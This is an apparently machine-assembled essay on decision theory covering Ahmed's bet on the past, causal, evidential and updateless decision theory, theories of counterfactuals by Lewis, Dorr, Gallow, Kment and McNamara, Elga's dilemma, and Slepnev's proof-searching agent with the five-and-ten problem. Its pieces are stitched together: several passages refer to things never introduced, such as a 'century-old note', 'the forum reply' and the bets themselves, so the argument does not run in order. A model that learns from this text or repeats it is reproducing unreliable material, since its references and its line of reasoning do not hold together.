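Skinner (2013), in *David Lewis on the logical possibility of time travel*, explains that Lewis's time traveller affects the past but does not alter it. The world without the traveller never existed, so his arrival did not replace it. Skinner is answering a reader who thought Lewis had said that people could alter the past. The confusion comes from a sentence in which Lewis says the traveller changes the past "from the unactualized way it would have been without him" to the way it actually is.

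Even "affects" may be too strong for Alice, because she sends nothing into the past. A time traveller causes things to happen there by being present. Ahmed considers a theory of causation that would make the word literally true of Alice. On this theory, one event depends causally on another whenever the correlation between them would persist if a free agent directly controlled the second. In a deterministic world, every act, including Alice's, would then cause the ancient state that caused it. Ahmed doubts that such a theory is about causation at all, but he says anyone who accepts it should conclude that everything we do causally influences the distant past.

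Later events can make a claim about the past true in quite an ordinary way. Suppose Alice took an umbrella this morning. If the day stays dry, then "This morning Alice took an umbrella she would not need" is true. The afternoon's weather makes that sentence true without affecting the morning. The sentence does not switch from false to true when the afternoon ends, although Alice is then better able to know whether it is true.

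Gaining that knowledge really changes Alice, but it doesn't change the past. Lewis calls a past event's going from forgotten to remembered a "Cambridge change", which is not a genuine change in the event. Learning about P also can't be Alice's reason for taking Bet 2, because she would learn just as much by taking Bet 1. She would find out that P is false and lose $1. To choose between the bets, she has to compare what follows from each, and whether that comparison uses anything more than evidence is a further question.

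### Is P about the past or about what it leads to?

The forum reply argues for this by comparing Alice to a program, which determines what it returns without altering its code. Likewise, a computer emulation of a person makes decisions without altering the stored brain image it started from. The reply holds that the same is true of ordinary people and physics, so Alice can determine what an ancient state leads to without changing that state.

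How well the comparison works depends on what P means. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Schwarz points out that Ahmed's first version of P, that the past is such as to cause Alice to take Bet 2, may not be about the past in the relevant sense. It implies that she will take the bet and that this will not be a matter of chance, but arguably nothing more. If so, Alice has ordinary control over whether P is true, much as the weather determines whether the sentence about the umbrella is true, and causal decision theory can also recommend Bet 2. It can recommend Bet 2 as well if Bob settles the bet by watching her, because her winnings then depend on her act and not on any ancient state.

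Ahmed's more exact version uses a specific date, Christmas Day in 10 million BC. Alice signals Bet 2 by lowering her hand, and P is the proposition that the state of the world on that day, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she lowers it. Schwarz thinks that even the phrase "actual laws" allows the looser reading. Ideally, he would state P as a list of possible states of the world on that date, which need not mention Alice or her hand. P would then be true if the real state is on the list.

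With P stated this way, Schwarz thinks causal decision theory might recommend Bet 1. His own intuition, so far as he has one, leans the same way, because the ancient state works like the prediction in Newcomb's problem. It would be good news for Alice if the state were on the list, but he doesn't think she has any control over that. Even if one says that the state would have been on the list had she lowered her hand, it would not be there *because* she lowered it. He does not hold this view firmly and is tempted to say there is no fact of the matter about what she should do.

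The list shows a limit of the comparison with a program. "This file returns 'bet 2' when someone runs it" seems to be about the file's output, and "This file is one of the following" seems to be about its code. But if the list contains exactly the files that return "bet 2", the two sentences are true of the same files. The same holds for ancient states if the laws are fixed. If Alice's decision settles what the state leads to, it also settles whether the state is on the list, so the bet is still about the past even when P is described in terms of consequences.

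Alice need not be selecting one ancient state over another. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate states, and each leads to an agent that runs the code S on the input "bets". S gives the same answer every time, so P is true in all 1,000 cases or in none. Alice is uncertain about P only because she is uncertain what S returns, and she learns nothing from her choice about which candidate is the real one. The two alternatives can share the same ancient state, but in one of them S gives an answer that it does not in fact give.

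Suppose that only 500 of the candidates lead to an agent running S. The other 500, which are equally likely, lead to an agent running unrelated code that takes Bet 1. Alice can't tell by introspection which code she runs. If S returns "bet 2", she can infer from taking Bet 2 that the real state was in the first group, so the choice distinguishes between ancient states, as in Ahmed's picture of separate roads. But an updateless agent doesn't need to suppose that its choice put the world in that group. Under the prior, returning "bet 2" has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = $0, and returning "bet 1" has an expected value of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−1) = −$1. The second group contributes the same amount to both totals, so it doesn't affect the choice.

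### Who or what controls the past?

Carlsmith agrees that nobody can change the past, but he argues that people can sometimes control it. He imagines a deterministic AI system that someone copies on Monday. On Friday, the two copies face the same choice in identical surroundings, far apart. Each can send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself. Because they always do the same thing, each ends up with $1,000,000 if they send the money and $1,000 if they don't. A copy that wants certain words to appear on the other's whiteboard only has to write them on its own. It couldn't make the two whiteboards differ, even if someone offered it $10 million to do so.

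The same reasoning applies across time. The system's state on Monday and the rules by which it develops were in place before Friday. If the system sends the money on Friday, it will always have been true that Monday's state, run forward by those rules, leads to sending. Carlsmith suggests testing this after Friday's choice by running an untouched copy of Monday's state with the same inputs. The copy will make the same choice. He contrasts this with changing what is in a fridge, which holds milk one day and juice the next. Monday's state does not change in this way, but the agent still decides on Friday what will always have been true of it.

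Carlsmith also points out that the future in a deterministic world is just as fixed as the past. He suggests that perhaps people can change the past about as much as they can change such a future, which is "not at all, and enough to matter for practical purposes". If so, someone who accepts that people control a fixed future needs a reason other than its being fixed to deny that they control the past. The obvious reason could be that causes run from past to future, but Carlsmith's example is meant to show that control can go beyond causation.

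One reader objected that Carlsmith's opening claim conflicts with his view that nobody can causally influence the past. The reader also denied that people control the past in any other sense, on the empirical grounds that nobody in the past could predict us well enough. Carlsmith replied that he was asking whether it *ever* makes sense to decide in this way, even in quite unrealistic cases, and that he had no strong view about how many real cases are like this. He kept the word "control" because deciding in this way is as strange as trying to control the past.

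Soares, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on functional decision theory, thinks much of the strangeness comes from the word "you". In notes addressed to Carlsmith, he distinguishes a whole person from the smaller decision procedure they follow. He does not think he personally can control the past, but he thinks his decision procedure can control what comes after each of its instances. A predictor that reasons accurately about the procedure's output counts as one of those instances. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is filled after the predictor has reasoned about the procedure and before the agent runs it, so the procedure controls something in the agent's past. Each instance still controls only what comes after it, so the procedure controls nothing that came before its earliest instance.

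Soares illustrates the distinction with two calculators. Someone uses one to check whether 7 divides 1,331 and places a bet based on the answer. Later, they use the other to check whether 1,331 is prime, a longer calculation that includes the same division step. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation caused the earlier bet. A person is like the longer calculation, and the predictor needs only the shared step. It might foresee that Soares will take one box without knowing what he would draw on a whiteboard.

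Carlsmith answered that it would still feel to him as if *he* were controlling something far away, because he identifies with his whole self. He also asked whether Soares doesn't control the output of his own algorithm, and Soares replied that the algorithm controls his output. Carlsmith found Soares's way of talking coherent and did not much mind whether people adopt it or his own. They do not disagree about what the agent should do in these cases.

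However, Soares's rule treats the century-old note differently from the ancient state. If the note's writer worked out what Alice's procedure would return, an instance of that procedure came before the note, so the procedure controls the note's contents. The state of the world in 10 million BC came before every instance, so the procedure does not control it. This is close to the forum author's view that Alice's influence does not extend back past some early date. When all 1,000 candidate states lead to S, the procedure can still return Bet 2 without controlling which state was real, because Bob pays out after Alice chooses and the payment depends on what S returns.

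### If the past is settled, why decide?

A fatalist might object that deciding is pointless. The ancient state and the laws have already settled which bet Alice takes, and P is already true or false, so it seems she doesn't need to deliberate.

The problem with this argument is that the past determines Alice's choice through her deliberation. One forum user compares the objection to complaining that a chess program wastes electricity by analysing positions when its move is predetermined. The program's code does determine the move, but only by carrying out the analysis. Similarly, `unfold(past)` cannot return an answer without working through Alice's deliberation. If she decides that, since everything is settled, she may as well take Bet 1 and hope for the $10, then that reasoning is part of how the past led to Bet 1, and she loses $1.

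The objection would also apply well beyond bets on the past. *Decision and foreknowledge* assumes that facts about the future are as fixed as facts about the past, and still asks how an agent should choose. If a fixed outcome made deciding pointless, a pedestrian would have no reason to look before crossing a road, since it is already a fact whether they will reach the other side. Yet whether they look helps determine that outcome.

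This reply assumes that an agent can make a genuine choice even if earlier events determine what it will be. Someone who rejects that assumption can say that Alice never faces a decision, so we can learn nothing from her case about how to decide. Ahmed answers with a version of the case that does not depend on determinism. Let Q be a claim about the ancient state of the world, and suppose the bets pay as follows.

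| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bet 1 | +$3 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$3 |

If Alice uses the same probability of Q for both bets, the expected payoff of Bet 1 is always $2 higher. But suppose the laws of nature involve chance, and they make Q 20% likely if she takes Bet 1 and 80% likely if she takes Bet 2. She can expect to lose 20 cents on Bet 1 and win 20 cents on Bet 2. The past no longer settles what she does, so the fatalist's argument lacks its starting premise. Her choice doesn't settle the past either, because if she takes Bet 2, there is still a 20% chance that Q was false all along and she loses $3.

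## What do causal theories hold fixed when they compare decisions?

A causal theory that recommends Bet 1 to Alice uses the same probability of P for both bets. The reason lies in the counterfactuals from which causal decision theorists build their alternatives. In the best-known version of the theory, which comes from Robert Stalnaker and from Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978), the utility of an act A is

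```
U(A) = sum over all outcomes O of
       P(if the agent did A, O would result) × V(O)
```

V(O) is the value of the outcome, and the probability is the agent's present confidence that the counterfactual is true. An evidential theorist uses the probability of O given A instead. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* illustrates the difference with a Rolex. Learning that someone owns one makes it more likely that they are rich, because mostly rich people buy them, but buying one makes a person poorer.

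### Closest worlds and small miracles

To apply the formula, we need to know when such a counterfactual is true. On the standard account, "if the agent did A, O would result" is true when O holds in the closest A-world, the possible world most like the actual one among those in which the agent does A. In 1979 David Lewis proposed a way of judging likeness that most causal decision theorists have adopted. On his proposal, the closest A-world matches the actual world until shortly before the act. Then a small event that the actual laws of nature forbid, such as a few neurons firing when they should not, leads the agent to do A. After this "miracle", everything follows the actual laws again.

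Suppose the million is in the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. The closest world in which the agent takes one box has the same past, so the million is there too and the agent gets $1,000,000. The same is true of the closest world in which the agent takes both boxes, except that the agent gets $1,001,000. If the box is actually empty, it is empty in both worlds. The counterfactuals "if I took one box, I would get $1,000,000" and "if I took both, I would get $1,001,000" are therefore true in the same circumstances. They have the same probability, so the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher.

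The forecast is wrong in one of the two worlds that a causal agent compares, however good the predictor's record. The agent therefore considers payoffs of $1,001,000 and $0, which the Newcomb program can never return.

The formula also assumes that each act has a definite outcome. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow shows that it can misvalue a bet when this assumption fails. Suppose a bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true, and both have probability zero. The formula then values the bet at $0, no worse than declining it. Lewis avoided this by using counterfactuals about chances, such as "if I took the bet, heads would have a chance of one half". Gallow argues that the other founders of causal decision theory also relied on counterfactuals,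 and disagreed mainly about how much those counterfactuals settle. The simple formula is enough for the cases below.

### Why backtracking counterfactuals are excluded

Lewis's account rules out backtracking counterfactuals. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, explains why with an example from Frank Jackson. Fred stands at the edge of a high roof with no net below, then steps down without jumping. One onlooker says that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. Another replies that Fred is not suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so if he had jumped, he would have lived. Both remarks seem acceptable, but the second onlooker is backtracking, because he infers a different past from a different act.

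If Fred put the backtracking counterfactual into the formula, jumping would look safe, and he would jump to his death. The same kind of counterfactual leads to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. "If I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it" makes one-boxing worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing worth $1,000. Lewis argued that backtracking counterfactuals do not describe what an act would cause, so causal theorists leave them out of both calculations.

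On Kment's view in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, we hold fixed whatever an act does not causally affect, whether it comes before or after the act. In Kment's example, someone declines to buy lottery ticket 17 just before a random draw, and 17 then wins. It seems true that they would have won if they had bought the ticket. We hold the result of the draw fixed, although it came after the decision, because buying a ticket has no effect on the draw. But it seems false that 17 would still have won if the company had used a different machine, since the choice of machine is among the causes of the result.

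An act also gets no extra utility merely for causing a good outcome. In another of Kment's cases, the world will improve tomorrow if either the agent or Mary presses a button, and Mary is certain to press hers this evening. If the agent presses first, the agent causes the improvement, and Mary's press has no effect. But the improvement would happen anyway, so an agent who cares only about the improvement has no reason to press, and the counterfactual formula gives pressing and not pressing the same utility.

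### What determinism does to the comparison

Since the past and the laws together fix what Alice does in a deterministic world, any alternative to her act needs a different past or a broken law. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, sets out the problem as four claims, each of which looks true:

- If Alice had chosen differently, nothing would have broken the laws of nature.
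- If she had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
- If she had chosen differently, something would have been different.
- If several things would have been true, then so would whatever follows from them together.

These claims cannot all be true, because the same laws and initial conditions imply the same history in every detail. A decision theorist cannot give up the claim that something would have been different, since every act would then lead to the actual outcome and have the same utility. Lewis gives up the claim that the laws would have been the same.

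Allowing a tiny miracle becomes a more serious problem when someone bets on the laws. In another of Ahmed's cases, Alice is almost certain that L, a deterministic system of laws, is true, and she must choose between two bets.

| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bet on L | $1 | $0 |
| Bet against L | $0 | $1 |

Nearly everyone thinks Alice should bet on L. On Lewis's account, though, both bets do equally well when L is true. If she bets on L, she wins $1, but if she had bet against it, a miracle would have made L false and she would still have won $1. If she bets against L, she wins nothing, but if she had bet on it, a miracle would have made L false and she would still have won nothing. When L is false and would have been false either way, betting against it does better.

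For example, suppose L has probability 0.99 and Alice is equally likely to choose either bet. If a false L would stay false whichever bet she chose, betting on L is worth 0.495 dollars and betting against it is worth 0.495 + 0.01 = 0.505 dollars. The theory therefore recommends betting against L, even though Alice is 99% sure that L is true and cannot affect whether it is.

The causal agent got into trouble with the bet on the past because it held the past fixed, and it gets into trouble with the bet on the laws because it lets the laws vary. McNamara retells a story by Cian Dorr that challenges the idea that ordinary counterfactuals let the laws vary in this way. Frank has devoted his career to defending L, which is in fact true. Lewis's account implies that if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, his career would have rested on a mistake, which seems plainly false.

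### Varying the past, or keeping both

Dorr gives up the claim about initial conditions. In his closest worlds, the actual laws hold without exception. Large-scale history is the same, but microscopic details differ all the way back. If Alice took Bet 2, the ancient state would be one that leads to Bet 2, so P would be true and she would win $1. In the bet on the laws, L stays true, so betting on it is worth $0.99 and betting against it is worth $0.01. The money in a box is part of large-scale history, so the agent's choice doesn't change it, and a causal agent can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

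Ahmed objects that a theory which lets the past depend non-causally on the act is no longer causal decision theory. Schwarz would prefer Dorr's version to evidential decision theory, but he agrees that it loses part of the motivation for causal decision theory. Nobody could praise Alice for bringing P about, so it is unclear why the truth of P should count in favour of Bet 2.

A bet on the initial conditions themselves is harder for Dorr. Gallow supposes that an agent is certain that these were a particular state c. One bet pays $10 if they were c and nothing otherwise. The other pays $1 if they were c and $11 otherwise. The agent should surely take the first bet. On Dorr's account, though, the initial conditions would not have been c if the agent had chosen differently. Someone who bets on c and gets $10 would therefore have got $11 by betting against it, and someone who bets against c and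 gets $1 would have got nothing by betting on it. Betting against c comes out $1 ahead in both cases. Dorr thinks that such situations are too outlandish for us to trust our intuitions about them. That is a fair point about this bet, since nobody could know the microscopic state of the early universe, but it is less persuasive from anyone who relies on intuitions about nearly perfect predictors.

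To keep both the past and the laws fixed, Gallow gives up the principle that lets us combine counterfactuals. On this account, an agent evaluates a counterfactual with a model of what influences what. Suppose the agent declined a $1 bet on a coin that landed heads. The winnings are B × H, where B is 1 for accepting and 0 for declining, and H is 1 for heads and −1 for tails. To find out what would have happened if the agent had accepted, we set B to 1 and keep H at 1, because accepting has no influence on the coin, and the result is a win of $1. Alice's act likewise has no influence on the laws or the initial conditions, so both stay fixed in the model, and she bets on L and on c.

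The drawback is that the alternative is no longer a complete possible world. It is true that the laws would have held and that the initial conditions would have been the same, but we can't combine these truths to conclude that Alice would have chosen as she did. Gallow also points out that writing down a model doesn't show that it is correct. Anyone could write one in which the American election depended on whether they cut their toenails on a certain day in November 2016, so the theory needs an independent account of which models are correct. The theory also doesn't solve the problem with Ahmed's original bet, because a model that treats P as unaffected by Alice's act still puts Bet 1 $9 ahead.

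| Account | What the alternatives share | Bet on the past | Bet on the laws | Bet on c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | The past until just before the act | Bet 1 | Against L | For c |
| Dorr | The laws and large-scale history | Bet 2 | For L | Against c |
| Gallow | The past and the laws | Bet 1 | For L | For c |

### Supposing only what the facts allow

Most people want the combination of Bet 2, for L and for c, which is missing from the table. Kment tries to get it by changing the rule for comparing acts. He holds fixed every fact that the decision does not causally affect, including the past and the laws. He rejects considering worlds where any of these facts fails as "a form of wishful thinking that has no place in rational choice". Under determinism these facts allow only one act, so he has the agent evaluate each act on the assumption that they allow it. To evaluate Bet 2, Alice assumes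 that the past and the laws allow it. Given determinism, they then require it, so P is true and she wins $1. By the same reasoning, she would lose $1 on Bet 1.

In general, the rule is a weighted average:

```
U(A) = D × (evidential value of A if the facts settle the act)
     + (1 − D) × (causal value of A if they do not)
```

D is the probability that the unaffected facts determine whether the agent does A, given that they allow A. An agent certain of determinism therefore follows evidential decision theory, and an agent certain that nothing determines the act follows causal decision theory.

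This makes Newcomb's problem depend on physics. Suppose a predictor is 99% accurate and an agent thinks the million is 50% likely to be there. If the agent believes that the past made its act 99.99% likely, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If it believes that the past made its act inevitable, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Kment replies that we should expect an abrupt change, because the agent should use the probability of the million given that the facts allow the act. That probability goes from 0.5 for both acts to 0.99 for one-boxing and 0.01 for two-boxing.

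Suppose an agent is merely unsure about determinism and thinks that, if it is true, the past was equally likely to require either act. With the same figures, one-boxing is better once D exceeds 1/980, which happens when the agent considers determinism more than about 0.2% likely. The rule therefore preserves two-boxing only for agents who are almost sure that determinism is false, and few causal decision theorists would want their advice to depend on that.

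The rule can also recommend betting against a probable law. Kment imagines an agent who wants to say something true and must either affirm or deny L. There is a 60% chance that L is true and, together with the past, requires the agent to deny L, and a 10% chance that L is true and, together with the past, requires the agent to affirm L. There is a 30% chance that L is false and the laws are indeterministic and allow both acts. To evaluate affirming L, the agent sets aside the 60% case, which leaves L with a probability of 10/40, or one quarter. To evaluate denying L, it sets aside the 10% case, which leaves a probability of 30/90, or one third, that L is false. So under the rule it should deny L, despite being 70% confident that L is true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection. In his version of the case, an evidential agent would affirm L, because L remains 70% likely given that the agent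 affirms it.

Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson proposed a smaller change. Their agent ignores an outcome of an act if it is certain that the act could lead to that outcome only by breaking a law. Alice then ignores the $10 win on Bet 1 and takes Bet 2. Kment responds with a case involving a coin tossed yesterday, with a 40% chance of heads. The first act wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. The second, which is the act P requires, wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. If P has probability 0.5, the counterfactual formula gives the first act a 70% chance of winning and the second 30%. Both acts can win or lose without breaking any law, so the agent ignores no outcomes. Yet an agent certain of determinism knows that the first act wins only if the coin landed heads, which has a 40% chance, while the second wins if it landed tails, which has a 60% chance.

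### Letting the context decide

McNamara keeps the counterfactual formula and argues that what we hold fixed depends on the context. If Caesar had fought in Korea, he would have used nuclear weapons or catapults, depending on whether we have modern armies or his own in mind. On this view, each context raises a question, and that question must have the same answer in the closest world as in the actual world. In a decision, the possible answers must be compatible with every option, and the agent's act must not causally affect which answer is true.

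In the bet on the laws, causal theories hold fixed whether L is true, which makes betting on L worth $0.99. In Newcomb's problem, they hold fixed whether the million is there, which leads to two-boxing. In the bet on the past, Alice could hold fixed either whether P is true or whether L is true. If she holds P fixed, Bet 1 comes out $9 ahead of Bet 2. If she holds L fixed, then wherever L is true, Bet 2 wins $1 and Bet 1 loses $1. She cannot hold both fixed, because P and L together rule out her taking Bet 1.

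McNamara's solution lets neither question constrain the comparison, so every way of ordering the worlds that Alice considers possible counts as acceptable. The probability of "if I did A, O would result" then equals the conditional probability of O given A. The causal formula therefore produces the same numbers as the evidential one, and Alice takes Bet 2.

The theory has to avoid this result in Newcomb's problem, where an agent could ask whether the predictor was right, and holding that answer fixed would favour one-boxing. The theory can exclude this question because, once the forecast is in place, the agent's act determines whether it is right, and the answers held fixed must not be ones the act affects. This works for an ordinary predictor, but it is less clear that it works in a case Kment describes, in which the agent is certain that the laws and the past guarantee a correct forecast.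 The act does not affect the laws, so a question about them would seem to qualify. The two questions would then compete as they do in Alice's case, and the theory would recommend one-boxing even though it was designed to protect two-boxing.

### Is there a decision to make?

Other causal theorists doubt that these bets are proper tests. James Joyce argues that if the past and the laws allow only one act, the agent has no real choice, so it should deliberate only about the possibility that they allow both acts. He therefore recommends Bet 1 in a version of the past bet where Alice is confident but not certain that determinism is true.

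Kment tests the idea of setting determinism aside with a bet on whether determinism is true. One option pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. The other loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. An agent who sets determinism aside compares only the payoffs if it is false, so it takes the second option for the $1, even if it thinks determinism is very likely. Kment also doubts the premise, because the past can settle an act through a genuine decision, which is also the answer to the fatalist.

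Schwarz leans weakly towards Bet 1 in the case about the past, and he agrees with Ahmed that someone with strong evidence for a law should affirm it. But his preferred theory gives no advice in either case, because it leaves "suppose I did the other thing" undefined when the relevant propositions already settle the act. The theory therefore avoids a bad recommendation about the laws, but it also fails to recommend affirming the law.

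He also warns that the wording of a bet can mislead. One example is a bet on the claim that everything is just as it actually is. The bet pays $1 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. A bet against the claim pays $10 if it is false and loses $1 if it is true. The claim is trivially true, so the bet on it cannot lose. Yet if an agent who bet on the claim had bet against it, the agent's bet would have been different from how it actually is, so the agent would seem to have won $10. The mistake is to read "actually" as whichever world turns out to be real in one place and as this particular world in another. Several versions of the bet on the past also contain the word "actually".

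### Betting on the laws while taking both boxes

Adam Elga turned the two kinds of bet into a dilemma, which Fusco sets out in detail. Let H be the proposition that the past is one that, under L, leads the agent to raise its hand. In the first problem, the agent bets on L by raising its hand and against L by keeping it down. In the second, the agent gets $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever it does, and an extra $1,000 for keeping its hand down. The second is a Newcomb problem with the past in place of the predictor, so a causal theorist should keep the hand down.

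Let the probability of L stay at 0.99 whichever act the agent supposes. If the agent supposes that it raises its hand, H must be at least 99% likely, because H must be true if L is true and the hand is up. If it supposes that it keeps its hand down, H is at most 1% likely. In the Newcomb problem, raising the hand is then worth at least $990,000 and keeping it down at most $11,000, so the agent takes only one box, even though it also bets on L.

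Whatever the numbers, no way of supposing an act that respects what L and H jointly rule out can support both betting on L and always taking both boxes. An agent that bets on L must think L is more likely supposing the hand is up than not-L is supposing the hand is down. H is at least as likely as L with the hand up, and at most as likely as not-L with the hand down. So H is more likely with the hand up, and raising the hand is better if the large prize is large enough compared with the small one.

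Fusco answers that the agent need not act on the same probabilities in both problems. As a causal agent deliberates, it learns what it is likely to do, and so what a predictor is likely to have foreseen. Suppose a reliable predictor left $10 in Hoboken if it foresaw that the agent would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if it foresaw that the agent would go there. An agent who starts out 75% confident that the predictor foresaw staying values staying at $7.50 and going at $3.75. It leans towards staying, becomes more confident that the money is in Hoboken, and stays. In a separate problem, another predictor paid $20 into the agent's account if it foresaw staying, and there is a visible $5 in Secaucus. Going is $5 better whatever the agent's probabilities, so the agent leans towards going, becomes more confident that the account is empty, and goes. The agent therefore starts with the same probabilities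 in both problems but acts on different ones. Elga's proof does not rule this out, because it concerns a single set of probabilities.

If the agent faces both problems at once, the payoffs add up. Staying is worth $30 or nothing, depending on the forecast, and going is worth $25 or $20. Neither option is better under both forecasts, so this is not a Newcomb problem, and a causal theorist is not already committed to going.

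The reply shows that a causal agent can consistently give both answers, but it doesn't remove the choice of what to hold fixed. Imagine that the agent has decided to bet on L and is sure that its hand will go up. It is at least as confident of H as it is that L and H are both true. If it holds H fixed and supposes that its hand stays down, L is false wherever H is true, so betting against L looks at least as good as betting on it. To prefer betting on L, the agent must let the past vary here, although it must keep the past fixed in the Newcomb problem.

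### What the alternatives share

These theories have no default act either, because the formula only ranks the options by their totals. The closest thing to a default is the "status quo" in the kind of deliberation that Fusco uses, which Brian Skyrms developed. Its value is the average utility of the agent's acts, weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is to do each one. The status quo is again only the agent's forecast of its own act. At each stage, the agent works out this average and becomes more inclined towards acts that beat it. Under Skyrms's rules, an agent who starts more than 60% confident of staying in Hoboken ends up with $10, while one who starts below that ends up with $15. Fusco favours a more permissive version that lets both agents travel to Secaucus.

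Causal theories compare decisions against a common background. On Lewis's account, every alternative branches off from the same past. An updateless agent's alternatives share only what does not depend logically on its output, which can be more or less than a causal agent holds fixed.

| Fact | Causal agent, on Lewis's account | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the million is in the box | Same for both acts | Depends on the output |
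| Whether P is true in Alice's bet | Same for both acts | Depends on the output |
| Whether L is true | Fails for an act that L and the past rule out | Same for both outputs |
| Whether there is a net below Fred | Same for both acts | Same for both outputs, unless someone placed it by predicting him |

An updateless agent can easily decide how to bet on the laws. Suppose its prior gives probability 0.99 to world programs that follow L and 0.01 to programs that do not. Its output doesn't affect which program is real, so betting on L is worth $0.99 and betting against it is worth $0.01. The same agent accepts Bet 2 and takes only one box in Newcomb's problem, so Elga's dilemma does not arise for it.

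Lewis's alternatives require a few neurons to violate the laws of physics. An updateless agent can hold fixed the laws and the initial state of the program, but it must then suppose that S gives an output it cannot give.

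## How can an agent work out what would follow from a decision it will not make?

Supposing that S gives an output it cannot give is harder than supposing a small miracle, because it conflicts with mathematics and not just with physics. If S("newcomb") is "one box", then saying it is "two boxes" is false in the same way as 7 × 8 = 57. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement. For example, if 7 × 8 = 57, then 57 = 56, because 7 × 8 is also 56. Subtracting 56 gives 1 = 0, and multiplying by 1,000,000 gives 1,000,000 = 0, so a box that contains $0 also contains $1,000,000. An agent that reasoned like this could prove any payoff for the option it will not take.

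*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues that decision theory needs an account of counterpossibles that avoids this collapse. People seem to reason informally about counterpossibles without such an account. For example, if P = NP were true, many problems that look hard would have fast solutions. Most computer scientists believe that P = NP is false, but nobody has proved that it is. It seems right that encryption on the internet would fail if P = NP were true, and this would still seem right after a proof that P = NP is false.

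Most philosophers' theories of counterfactuals make every counterpossible true, since no possible world makes the "if" part true and the rest false. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, gives counterexamples from the theory of computation. No algorithm can decide which formulas of logic are valid, and none can decide which programs eventually halt. Jenny counts it as true that if the first problem were decidable, the second would be too, but as false that every question of arithmetic would then be decidable. If Jenny is right, some counterpossibles are false, and mathematicians can tell which. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on functional decision theory, acknowledges that every known formulation of that theory requires some counterpossibles to be true and others false.

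### Searching for proofs

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes an agent that gets by with ordinary implication. The program `agent()` can read its own code and the code of `world()`, so nothing about the situation is uncertain. It reasons in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about what programs return. The procedure has three steps:

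1. Check every formal proof up to some maximum length.
2. Collect the proved statements of the form "`agent()` = a implies `world()` = u".
3. Find the statement with the largest u, and return its a.

In Slepnev's model of Newcomb's problem, where 1 stands for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, the agent can prove that returning 1 leads to 1,000,000 and that returning 2 leads to 1,000. Both proofs use only the fact that the forecast and the act are calls to the same program, so they don't depend on the code inside `agent()`. The agent finds both proofs and returns 1.

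An implication in this sense is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false, so it is vacuously true whenever its first part is false. Once the agent has returned 1, the statement about two-boxing is vacuously true. The statement about one-boxing isn't vacuous, because the agent made its first part true by acting on that statement.

### Why the rejected option looks possible

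If `agent()` returns 1, the statement "`agent()` = 2 implies `world()` = 5,000,000" is also vacuously true. Peano arithmetic can prove it, because a step-by-step record of the agent's run amounts to a proof that `agent()` = 1. An agent that found a proof of this statement would take both boxes and expect five million dollars.

Slepnev argues that this cannot happen. Suppose the search found a short proof that `agent()` is not 2. A few more lines would prove that returning 2 leads to $5,000,000, which is more than the genuine $1,000,000, so the agent would return 2. Peano arithmetic can prove what the program actually returns, so it would prove both that `agent()` is 2 and that it is not. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then, the search contains no such short proof. A step-by-step record of the agent's run does prove that `agent()` is not 2, but that proof is not short, because the run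 includes checking all the other proofs.

A commenter adds that the agent can find only one payoff for each option. If it could prove that two-boxing leads to both $1,000 and $2,000, it could prove that it does not two-box, and the same argument would apply. The agent's theorems about two-boxing therefore look like part of a description of an ordinary world in which it gets $1,000. *Controlling Constant Programs* concludes that this world appears only because of limits on what the agent can prove. If the agent takes one box, the claim that the program returns 1,000 is inconsistent with the program's code.

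Another commenter asks why the agent cannot follow this argument itself, conclude that it will not two-box, and so create the contradiction after all. The agent cannot because the argument assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which the agent cannot prove within Peano arithmetic. Someone outside the program can assume consistency, or just run the program, and see that two-boxing was never possible.

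The method works only for counterfactuals about the agent's own output. Slepnev says that an agent that reasoned about another agent this way would "fail miserably". If it can prove that the other agent will cooperate, it can also prove that any payoff at all would follow if that agent defected. The reasoning agent can't make this proof false by its own action, as it can with a proof about itself.

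### The five-and-ten problem

Small changes to the procedure can make the agent fail at very easy problems. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent that wants only money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill.

```
def universe():
    if agent() == 10: return 10
    if agent() == 5:  return 5

def agent():
    search for a proof, with x > y, that
        agent() = 5 implies universe() = x, and
        agent() = 10 implies universe() = y
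    if the search finds one: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

The agent searches for a proof that taking the $5 bill yields x dollars and taking the $10 bill yields y dollars, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds a proof in which x is greater than y, so it takes the $5. It seems that no such proof should exist, since the $10 bill is obviously worth more.

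The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. One might expect a system to endorse its own proofs in this way for every statement, but it does so only for statements that it can already prove. Let P be the statement "if the agent returns 5, the universe returns 5, and if the agent returns 10, the universe returns 0". The argument goes as follows:

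1. Suppose that P is provable. Then a long enough search finds a proof of P.
2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent returns 5.
3. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half is vacuously true.
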